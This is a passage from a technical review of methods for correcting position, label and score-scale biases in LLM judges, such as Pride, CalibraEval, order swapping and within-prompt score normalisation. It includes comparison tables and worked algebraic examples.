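Li and colleagues tested a related method, Pride, originally designed for multiple-choice questions. It shows the judge the same responses in different arrangements, averages the probability the judge gives each label, and divides the judge's probabilities by that average. Each response appears under both labels, so real differences in quality largely cancel in the average, and the method needn't assume that the true labels are balanced. Like batch calibration, it then applies one fixed prior to every pair.

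The table compares Pride with Li and colleagues' own method, CalibraEval. "Imbalance" is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a judge's two accuracies, one when A is right and one when B is right. Agreement is in percent.

| Judge and benchmark | Imbalance, uncorrected | Imbalance, Pride | Agreement, uncorrected | Agreement, Pride | Agreement, CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 16.4 | 11.6 | 67.1 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
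| Qwen-14B, MT-Bench | 17.2 | 16.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3.5, MT-Bench | 7.7 | 6.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RewardBench | 15.0 | 7.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen-14B, RewardBench | 11.6 | 4.2 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5, RewardBench | 16.8 | 8.5 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

On the human votes in MT-Bench, Pride raised agreement by 3.6 points for one judge and changed it by 0.3 points or less for the other two. On RewardBench it cut the imbalance by about half or more, but agreement rose by only about 1 point. Given the number of labels that changed, we would expect this if most of them belonged to close pairs.

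CalibraEval learns a curve that corrects the judge's probability of A. It chooses the curve that makes the verdicts most consistent when the letters or positions change, with a penalty that prevents the curve from always outputting 0.5. The curve cannot slope downwards, so with two labels it too amounts to a single threshold, though not necessarily at the batch mean. Its gains in the table range from 0.3 to 3.6 points, which suggests that a better-placed threshold can help weak judges by a few points at most. For Qwen-72B on RewardBench, it reduced the imbalance from 4.0 to 0.9 but raised agreement only from 87.2% to 88.1%.

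Pride improved consistency for five of the six judges on average, but slightly reduced it for GPT-4o, from a kappa of 0.781 to 0.775. Li and colleagues also found that both methods helped less when the judge was given more worked examples, possibly because the examples introduced other biases.

Experiments with judge instructions support the same conclusion, but less directly. *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* compared many paraphrases of an instruction for Llama-3-8B and found that agreement with people peaked when the judge chose A about half the time. Searching for the most balanced instruction raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral-7B. The share of A verdicts tracked human agreement more closely than a measure borrowed from batch calibration did. Rewording an instruction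 can also change how well the judge does the task, so these gains may be larger than a new threshold alone would bring.

Liu and colleagues ran the closest test for single scores. They estimated the judge's prior by averaging its predictions, as batch calibration does, and then replaced it with the human prior, with mixed results.

### Balanced data without balanced verdicts

Batch calibration can leave a judge's verdicts lopsided even when the true labels are balanced. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked two open models whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, and exactly half of the extracts did. The researchers tested 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and called a combination degenerate if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases.

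| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed worked examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar labelled cases | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Neither correction made much difference overall, but giving the model three similar cases with their right answers eliminated the problem. Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed preference for one label cannot replace examples chosen for each case. They counted lopsided verdicts but did not report how accurate the corrected verdicts were, and the task they studied was not LLM judging.

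They do not explain why batch calibration left so many combinations lopsided, but it could happen in two ways. The correction can leave an existing imbalance in place. If a model gives "fault" a probability of 0.99 on 90 extracts and 0.01 on 10, the mean is 0.892, and using it as the threshold changes no verdicts. The correction can also create an imbalance. Suppose a model gives "fault" 0.95 on 10 extracts, 0.52 on 45 and 0.48 on 45. The mean is 0.545, so the model reports a fault in 55% of cases before the correction and only 10% after. A threshold at the median would avoid this, but it would force an even split even if the model could barely tell the extracts apart.

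### A separate prior for each input

Some developers choose different worked examples for every input, usually the most similar ones. A model's label prior depends on the examples in its prompt, so a single batch average may not suit any particular input. Developers can instead estimate the prior separately for each input by running many other inputs with the same examples. With 1,000 pairs and 100 extra inputs for each, this takes 100,000 extra calls.

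*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the prior from the worked examples. Just before the model processes an example's correct label, it assigns that label a probability. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. In tests on four datasets, the greater the surprise, the more adding an example shifted the model's prior towards that example's label.

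The method records the log-probability of every label at each example, with the sign reversed for the correct label. A small neural network takes these numbers in order as input and outputs an adjustment for each label, which the method adds to that label's log-probability for the new input. Tan and colleagues train the network on labelled data, but running it requires no extra language model calls per input.

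On eight classification datasets, the method raised average accuracy over the uncorrected model by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison with ordinary batch calibration is uneven because batch calibration uses no labels. Tan and colleagues did not test the method on LLM judges.

For a judge, it would matter only if each pair came with its own worked examples. If every pair shares the same examples in the same order, the network receives the same numbers and returns the same adjustment each time, so the correction is again a single threshold. If the instruction has no examples, the method has no input. It also can't detect a bias that varies with the language or length of the responses being judged, because its adjustment depends only on the examples that precede them.

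## Judging each pair in both orders

Batch calibration subtracts the same number from every pair's score. A developer who runs the judge twice on each pair, swapping the responses the second time, can measure the bias on that pair without assuming anything about the rest of the batch.

### The algebra

Let q be the log-odds that response 1 deserves on its merits, and b the extra log-odds that the judge gives to whichever response comes first and carries the label A. Response 1 then gets q + b when it comes first and q − b when it comes second. The average is

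((q + b) + (q − b)) / 2 = q,

and half the difference is b. The bias cancels whatever its size, even if it differs from pair to pair. Batch calibration removes only the average bias, b̄, and leaves q + b − b̄.

Suppose the bias is 2 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1. On a pair with q = −0.5 and b = 2, the judge's log-odds for response 1 are 1.5. Batch calibration subtracts the average bias, which leaves 0.5, so the worse response still wins. In the other order, the log-odds for response 1 are −2.5, and averaging 1.5 and −2.5 gives the correct −0.5.

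The developer should swap the responses but keep the label A first. In the earlier example with four arrangements, response 1 deserved −0.4, the letter A added 0.4 and first place added 1.0. Swapping only the responses gives response 1 log-odds of 1.0 and −1.8, which average −0.4. If each response keeps its letter when it moves, the log-odds are 1.0 and −1.0, which average 0 because the 0.4 from the letter A doesn't cancel.

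For b to cancel, it also has to be the same in both orders. If being shown first adds 2 for response 1 but only 1 for response 2, the average is q + 0.5. With only two readings, you cannot distinguish that 0.5 error from a real difference in quality.

The combined verdict is always the same whichever order the developer runs first, so the developer can't use its consistency under swapping to tell whether swapping helped.

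### Two ways to average

For a pair with q = 0.5 and b = 2, the log-odds of response 1 in the two orders are 2.5 and −1.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

With two labels, both methods always pick the same winner and differ only in confidence, because the average probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the two log-odds add up to more than zero. If the bias is a constant added to the log-odds, the 0.62 from averaging log-odds is right, and averaging probabilities is too cautious. The shortfall grows with the bias, and at b = 4 the average probability is only 0.51. But a judge whose verdict flips so strongly with the order may be unable to tell the responses apart, and then 0.51 could match human judgments better. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues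 both averaged probabilities and did not test averaging log-odds.

Averaging log-odds is risky when a judge is nearly certain in both orders. Suppose it gives label A a probability of 0.99999 when response 1 is A, and 0.9999 when response 2 is A. The average probability for response 1 is 0.50005, but averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.76, entirely because of a difference in the fifth decimal place.

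If the judge can also call a tie, averaging the probabilities and averaging their logarithms can give different verdicts. Suppose the probabilities of response 1, a tie and response 2 are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in one order and 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69 in the other. Response 1 has the highest average probability, at 0.455. Averaging the logarithms makes the tie the winner, because it is the only verdict with a probability above 0.01 in both orders.

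### Combining before or after choosing

The judge picks the same response in both orders when the difference in quality outweighs the bias. If the bias is larger, it picks the same label twice, and the two verdicts cancel out. The pair with log-odds of 2.5 and −1.5 would then count as a tie, even though the judge preferred response 1 more strongly than response 2. Combining the probabilities before choosing a winner preserves this difference in strength.

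Wang and colleagues also compared the two approaches with a three-way verdict of A, B or a tie, taking the top verdict either in each order or after averaging the two distributions. These are the agreement rates in percent:

| Judge | RewardBench, verdicts combined | RewardBench, probabilities combined | MT-Bench, verdicts combined | MT-Bench, probabilities combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with explanation | 56.7 | 73.1 | 57.5 | 78.1 |
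| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 52.4 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 88.1 | 88.4 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o, without | 89.3 | 90.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

Ties probably explain nearly all of Llama's gain. A tie earns half a point, so a score of 56.7% suggests that the judge tied on most pairs. If it was right on 80% of the pairs it decided, then about 78% of all pairs were ties, and combining the probabilities picked the right response on roughly 71% of those. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have left agreement at 56.7% on average, so the gain is more than an effect of the scoring.

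But much of the problem came from offering Llama a tie. When it could answer only A or B, still with an explanation, combining the verdicts gave 68.9% agreement on RewardBench, 12 points higher than with the tie option. Combining the probabilities instead raised agreement by another 5 points, to 74.2%. On MT-Bench, combining the verdicts gave 76.2% and combining the probabilities gave 80.0%. Removing the tie option also reduced position bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's judgments in the two orders differed by an average of 0.68 with the tie option and 0.36 without it.

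The developer doesn't have to merge the distributions first, as long as they keep the strength of each preference until combining the two orders. When Wang and colleagues took the mean in each order and then averaged the two means, Llama scored 73.2% on RewardBench, the same as when they merged the distributions and took the mean.

For soft labels, the developer should keep the averaged probability rather than pick a winner. Picking the top verdict after merging raised Llama's squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong choice on an uncertain pair gets the full penalty. Using the mean of the merged distribution lowered the error to 0.222.

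If a judge returns only text, the developer gets two verdicts but no token probabilities to weigh them by. The developer then can't expect swapping the order to raise agreement with people over the whole dataset, but swapping shows which labels depend on the order. Suppose 9% of pairs flip, and the judge agrees with people on 85% of the others. Overall agreement is about 82%, and dropping the flipped pairs raises it to 85% on the rest. The dropped pairs are mostly close ones, so the training data lose examples of small differences. Li and colleagues also warn that discarding inconsistent verdicts, or calling them ties, may throw away useful information.

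### Swapping and human rankings

Liu and colleagues tested swapping in PairS, a method that ranks texts by sorting them through pairwise comparisons. They ran each comparison in one order or averaged the probabilities from both, and then measured how well the ranking matched human ratings of coherence. The table gives Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 10 runs:

| Judge | News Room (summaries) | SummEval (summaries) | HANNA (stories) |
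|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 → 57.7 | 25.6 → 32.9 | 33.0 → 34.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 38.9 → 40.5 | 15.6 → 16.2 | 29.2 → 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 → 56.7 | 36.8 → 38.5 | 37.6 → 37.8 |

The correlation rose in all nine cases, by an average of 2.2. Mistral's gain of 7.3 on SummEval is an outlier, and the other eight gains average 1.5. The gains on HANNA are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.2 to 3.2.

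Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's small gains to overconfidence. If a judge gives the label A almost all the probability in both orders, each response's average probability is close to 0.5 and reveals little about its quality. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 gained more than either of the other judges on News Room.

### Pride: measuring the bias on a sample

A developer who can't afford to judge every pair in both orders can do this for a sample and use the bias measured there to correct the rest. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues developed Pride for this purpose in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). They found that moving every right answer to option A raised one Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

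The developer has the pairwise judge compare a small sample of the pairs, such as 5%, in both orders. On each of these pairs, the log-odds of A are q + b and −q + b, which average to b. The developer then takes the mean of b over the sample as the prior and subtracts it from the log-odds of all the other pairs, which the judge sees only once.

The original application had four or five options per question. Trying every order of four options takes 24 calls, and rotating them so that each option appears once under each letter takes four. Reordering the options for only 5% of the questions therefore saves many calls. With two responses, judging only 5% of the pairs in both orders reduces the average from 2 calls per pair to 1.05.

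With the same number of calls, Pride can estimate the prior more precisely than batch calibration. Suppose that, in log-odds, quality has a standard deviation of 2 and bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. Using 100 calls to average 100 pairs in random order, as in batch calibration, gives a standard error of about 0.21. Using them to judge 50 pairs in both orders, as in Pride, reduces it to 0.07 because differences in quality no longer add noise.

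This method assumes that the judge's preference for a label is independent of what the responses contain. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a model's preferred letters were only moderately similar across subjects. They traced the preference mainly to the letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a measure of the imbalance between options fell from 5.5 to 1.0 when they removed the letters, but only to 5.1 when they shuffled them.

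### CalibraEval: learning a correction curve

CalibraEval's correction curve, g, does not assume that the prior is a constant added to the log-odds. Li and colleagues fit it to three readings of each pair:

- s₀: response 1 is A and comes first.
- s₁: response 1 is still A, but comes second.
- s₂: response 2 is A and comes first.

In the example with four arrangements, these probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.86. Without any bias they would be 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. The method looks for the curve that minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

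[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².

The first term is zero when swapping the responses reverses the verdict, and the second is zero when changing only the display order has no effect. The third term rewards corrected probabilities that differ when the responses are swapped, which keeps g from always returning 0.5. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Building the curve requires no human labels. They sort all the readings from lowest to highest and give each one a positive step. The curve's height at any reading is the sum of the steps up to that point divided by the sum of all the steps, so the curve can only rise. Gradient descent adjusts the step sizes, and a second fitting procedure extends the curve to probabilities not in the sample.

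One curve cannot fully correct a judge that is biased by both letter and position. In the example, the right threshold for choosing A is 0.80 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, but a single curve applies the same threshold to both orders.

The table averages the results over RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. Agreement is in percent, and kappa measures consistency:

| Judge | Agreement, uncorrected | Agreement, Pride | Agreement, CalibraEval | Kappa, uncorrected | Kappa, CalibraEval |
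|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 0.311 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 0.287 | 0.357 |
| Qwen-72B | 86.2 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 0.407 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 0.781 | 0.785 |

CalibraEval raised agreement by an average of 1.2 points, and Pride raised it by 0.5. On the human votes in MT-Bench, most of the benefit went to two weak judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-14B. For the other four, neither method added more than about 0.3 points. CalibraEval improved Qwen-72B slightly on RewardBench, but on MT-Bench the judge's agreement fell by less than 0.1 points.

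Li and colleagues also fitted the curve with only one kind of swap. For GPT-3.5 on RewardBench, agreement was 65.3% without correction. It was still 65.3% when the curve used only swapping the letters, 66.0% when it used only swapping the display order, and 67.1% when it used both.

The comparison omits the most obvious baseline, which is averaging the judge's results for each pair across arrangements. Li and colleagues had the data for this, because they estimated each correction from the whole test set and so had already run the judge on every pair in more than one arrangement. They did not report how well averaging works, so it is unclear whether a learned curve beats plain swapping when both use the same results.

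### The cost of a second call

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. A judge that answers immediately writes very few tokens, so most of the cost is for input. *Reliability without Validity* lists April 2026 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, the input for 100,000 pairs of 2,000 tokens each costs $500 or $1,000 in one order and twice that in both. If the judge reasons before answering, the second call also doubles the cost of the reasoning tokens.

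Estimating a correction from a sample takes fewer calls than judging every pair in both orders. When Li and colleagues fitted CalibraEval's correction curve to 10% of the data, the method kept more than 85% of its improvement in GPT-3.5's consistency. With three calls for each sampled pair and one for each of the rest, the average is 1.2 calls per pair.

A developer could also swap only the pairs whose label might change. The first reading is q + b, so it has the same sign as q if its magnitude is larger than that of any plausible b. If a sample judged in both orders shows that the magnitude of the bias almost never exceeds 2, only pairs with a first probability between 0.12 and 0.88 need a second call. The other labels are unlikely to change, though their probabilities still include the bias.

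When the goal is a ranking, choosing which pairs to compare can save more calls than judging each pair in both orders adds. Comparing every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 calls. A merge sort needs at most 49 comparisons, or 98 calls using both orders. Liu and colleagues found that their sorted rankings using both orders generally matched human ratings better than win rates or Elo scores computed from all 240 calls.

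The extra work of judging both orders can be moved to training. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, some developers train a judge by rewarding verdicts that are correct and stay the same in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect as part of a statistical model of the comparisons, separately from the step that aligns the judges with people.

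### Biases that swapping leaves in place

Like shuffling, swapping does not correct a preference for long answers, because that preference follows the answer into either position. If response 1 gains l because it is longer, its log-odds are q + l + b in one order and q + l − b in the other. Averaging them cancels b but leaves q + l. If q is −0.3 and l is 0.5, response 1 wins with log-odds of 0.2 even though it is the worse response. Swapping also does not correct a preference for a confident tone, for lists, or for text from the judge's own model family.

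Comparing responses side by side may strengthen such preferences. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that length and tone sway both people and language models more when they compare responses directly than when they score each one separately.

*Reliability without Validity* reports little length bias in recent judges. For all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is weak evidence, because the correlation doesn't control for answer quality. If longer answers are usually better, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero could mean that the judge penalises length. The paper also used only one judge instruction and does not claim that length bias has disappeared.

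### Position bias in the judges of 2026

The same audit measured position bias in models released up to April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. It judged each pair in both orders and defined the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for A. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, worse than GPT-4o at 0.045. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest bias, at 0.192.

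These figures probably reflect something besides position. If a judge never calls a tie, the measure cannot exceed half the share of verdicts that flip. Llama 3.3 70B flipped 7.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts, which would allow a score of 0.039 at most, but it scored 0.057. Ties, or differences between the two test runs, must account for the rest. The measure can also miss bias, since a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on equally many others scores zero.

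The flip rate avoids both problems and shows how many pairs swapping could affect. The audit measured it for 16 judges, and the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 12.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, and the open model GLM-5 flipped on 9.6% and 22.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

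A judge that does well on one dataset may still be heavily biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in the audit but strongly preferred the second position on SummEval. *BayesJudge* puts that bias at −2.35, where zero means no bias, compared with −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The flip rate also limits how much agreement can improve. If combining the probabilities picks the right response on a fraction m of the flipped pairs, agreement rises by the flip rate times (m − 0.5). With m at 0.7, the median judge would gain 1.8 points on MT-Bench and 3.4 on JudgeBench. If m is 0.6, as it might be on very close pairs, the gains would be half as large.

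## Putting scores on one scale across prompts

When a judge scores responses one at a time, there is no response order to swap, but its scores can still be hard to compare. A judge may score every response to one user prompt higher than every response to another, and rewording the judge instruction may also shift its scores. A shift that affects all responses to the same user prompt equally cancels when a developer compares two of them, but rewording the instruction can change which response wins.

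### Three ways to rescale scores within a prompt

Centring subtracts the average score of a prompt's responses from each response's score. Standardising also divides the result by the standard deviation of those scores. Rank normalisation keeps only the order of the responses, for instance by giving the best 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between.

Suppose a judge scores three birthday greetings written for one prompt and three mathematical proofs written for another. The last column gives ratings from people:

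| Response | Judge's score | Centred | Standardised | Rank | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting 1 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 1 | 7 |
| Greeting 2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Greeting 3 | 7.6 | −0.6 | −1.39 | 0 | 9 |
| Proof 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.22 | 1 | 2 |
| Proof 2 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Proof 3 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.22 | 0 | 4 |

The highest-scoring proof has a lower raw score than the lowest-scoring greeting. After any of the three steps, that proof ranks first in the whole list, alone or tied.

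Within a prompt, centring changes nothing. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores of two responses to the same prompt and m the prompt's mean. The difference after centring is

(s₁ − m) − (s₂ − m) = s₁ − s₂,

so the same response wins by the same margin. This holds for any number m that the two responses share, whether or not it is the mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the Bradley-Terry training objective is unchanged for the same reason. Centring therefore cannot raise or lower a judge's agreement with human preference labels.

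### What standardising does to margins

Standardising cannot change the winner either, because dividing by a positive number keeps the order. But it changes the margin, which matters to a developer who keeps only pairs with a clear difference in score.

With two responses, standardising erases the margin between their scores. If the scores differ by d, each lies d/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the results are always 1 and −1. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation and returns 0.71 and −0.71.) A pair scored 7.01 and 7.00 looks the same as a pair scored 9 and 1, so a filter on the margin keeps either every pair or none. If the developer treats the difference of 2 as log-odds to make soft labels, every winner gets a probability of 0.88. Rank normalisation loses the same information, since it always gives 1 and 0.

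With more responses, standardising preserves some information about the margins, but it can make trivial differences look large. Scores of 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00 standardise to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same values as for the three proofs. This is a risk with judges that use only a small part of their scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B's scores for solutions to maths problems were heavily concentrated near 10 out of 10.

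### Choosing responses across prompts

Centring matters when a developer picks the best responses from a whole dataset. In the example, a cut-off of 7 keeps all the greetings and no proofs, while the top three centred scores belong to one proof and two greetings. Centring removes an error if the judge scores proofs too low, but it removes useful information if the proofs really are worse.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 user prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They selected the 30% of responses that a model scored highest, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. Random selection would have given an average human rating of 2.83. Selecting by raw scores from six reward models gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, and subtracting the prompt average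 lowered all six, by 0.07 to 0.33. It also lowered the average human rating for two LLM judges, by 0.098 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When the researchers used separate prompts to choose how much of the prompt average to subtract from the reward models' scores, the best amount was nearly always zero.

Yet the judges exaggerated the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings lay between prompts, compared with 60% for Sonnet's scores and 55% for Haiku's. On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset, almost none of the variation in human ratings lay between prompts, compared with about half for the judges' scores. Centring might do better on HelpSteer2, but the selection tests used other data.

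An absolute cut-off may not work on a new dataset even when scores are not centred. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60% in HelpSteer2.

Better selection did not lead to a measurably better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model on preference data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores, and neither of two LLM judges preferred one to the other. The test could easily have missed a difference, because the judges gave the same answer in both response orders on at most 27% of the prompts.

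### Correlations pooled over prompts

Differences between prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. Across all six responses in the example, the judge's scores correlate at 0.70 with the human ratings, although the judge ranks both the greetings and the proofs in exactly the wrong order. Centring both sets of numbers within each prompt changes the correlation to −0.85.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. These figures imply that differences within prompts contributed only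 about 0.06 of the 0.47.

Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved just 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied two-thirds of the pairs, and centring cannot break ties. Landesberg also fitted a rising curve for each of five judges, mapping the judge's scores to the reference scores. This increased the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the chosen responses almost unchanged, because a rising curve keeps the responses in the same order.

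A developer making preference labels should therefore look at the correlation within prompts. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two ways of calculating correlation, and figures from papers that calculate it differently are not comparable.

### Matching the judge's scores to people's

To replace a judge's prior over scores with the human one, Liu and colleagues used

corrected p(s | y) ∝ p(s | y) × h(s) / m(s),

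where p(s | y) is the judge's probability of giving response y the score s, h(s) is the share of human scores equal to s, and m(s), the estimate of the judge's prior, is its average probability of s over all the responses. As noted earlier, the correction removed only part of the error on the HANNA stories and increased the error on the SummEval summaries.

The formula is right if the judge and people have the same standards and if m(s) and h(s) are their true priors. Liu and colleagues took the remaining error as a sign that the standards differ, so that the judge and people give a 4 to different stories.

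The gap that remained on HANNA is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the correction can fall short even when the standards are identical. Suppose half the texts are good, half are poor, and the only scores are "high" and "low". People give "high" to 80% of the good texts and 20% of the poor ones. A judge weighs the evidence the same way but starts with a 4-to-1 prior for "high", so its probabilities of "high" are 0.94 for good texts and 0.50 for poor ones. Its average is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for people. The formula lowers the judge's probabilities to 0.86 and 0.28, which are closer to 0.80 and 0.20 but still too high. The judge's average output reflects the quality of the texts as well as its prior, so dividing by it removes only part of the prior. Human scores are also noisy, so even a perfect correction would leave some error.

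The rise on SummEval is harder to explain this way, since an incomplete correction should still help. The rankings also support Liu and colleagues' view. When their four judges scored coherence directly, the Spearman correlation with human scores was only 0.12 to 0.44 on SummEval and 0.22 to 0.35 on HANNA. A shared prior is unlikely to cause this, because it would move the scores up or down but leave the texts in much the same order. When GPT-4-turbo compared texts instead of scoring them, its correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on SummEval and from 0.35 to 0.44 on HANNA, which fits their suggestion that standards differ less in comparisons.

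A developer can always make the distribution of the judge's scores match the distribution of human scores. If people give 10% of texts a 1 and 20% a 2, the developer gives a 1 to the lowest 10% of the judge's ranking, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. This does not improve the ranking itself.

### Putting several judges on one scale

Judges differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human level on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest scored them 189 points below it. All the judges had similar correlations with human scores, so correlation did not reveal the difference. Adding a constant to a judge's scores would not correct them, because the judges on average scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

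The usual adjustment is to standardise each judge's scores with that judge's own mean and standard deviation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends estimating these on separate data, and warns that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across judges. Standardising matters more when different judges score different responses. It may change little when every judge scores every response, since a lenient judge then raises all the averages equally. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where 12 models judged one another's answers, it did not change the final ranking.

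Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjust comparisons instead of scores. They had ten models judge one another's responses and gave each model an Elo rating from each judge. Elo is a rating system from chess, and after each comparison it changes a model's rating by

K × (r − p),

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the probability of winning implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and replaces r with a number between 0 and 1. Its inputs describe how similar the two responses are to each other and to the judge's own response to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount a judge's preference for text like its own. Training needs no human labels. It pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

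On 100 new prompts with human labels, the standard deviation between judges' ratings fell by 63%, from 194 to 71. The average judge's correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings reached 0.89, so a developer who has already run all ten judges would do better to average them. These correlations are based on ratings of only ten models, and Zhang and colleagues did not report agreement on individual pairs.

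Another version, trained without the inputs based on the judge's own response, reduced the standard deviation between judges slightly further, to 66. But the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below the 0.65 of the uncorrected judges. Making judges agree more with one another can therefore lower their correlation with human ratings.

Averaging many judges also reduces random error less than it would if the judges were independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation between 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those levels, averaging any number of judges reduces random error no more than about two independent judges would on the first two datasets, or 1.4 on the third. An error that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, stays in the average.

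### Rewording the judge instruction

Rewording a judge's instruction changes some verdicts and not others, so it doesn't simply add the same amount to every score. A constant shift would cancel between two responses scored with the same wording, as a prompt's mean does. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent instruction changed which response the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. Changing the numerical scale can also affect scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's average scores for the same responses differed across 13 numerical scales, even after conversion to a common range.

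A judge can also disagree with itself when the wording stays the same. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, allowed for this by giving 25 judges each item twice under each of two wordings. They then measured how much less often a judge's verdicts matched across wordings than within one:

| Task | Loss in matching verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scoring a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
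| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. Dividing the scores into two groups, 4 or more and less than 4, removed 59% of it. This suggests that preference labels from direct comparisons are less sensitive to wording than individual scores. The test measured only consistency, so it does not show which wording produced scores that agreed better with human judgments.

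*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models with five wordings of each instruction. Agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 when the wording stayed the same and averaged 0.40 when it changed. But on the three datasets with human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the default wording's. Rewording changed which responses the judges got wrong much more than it changed how well they did overall.

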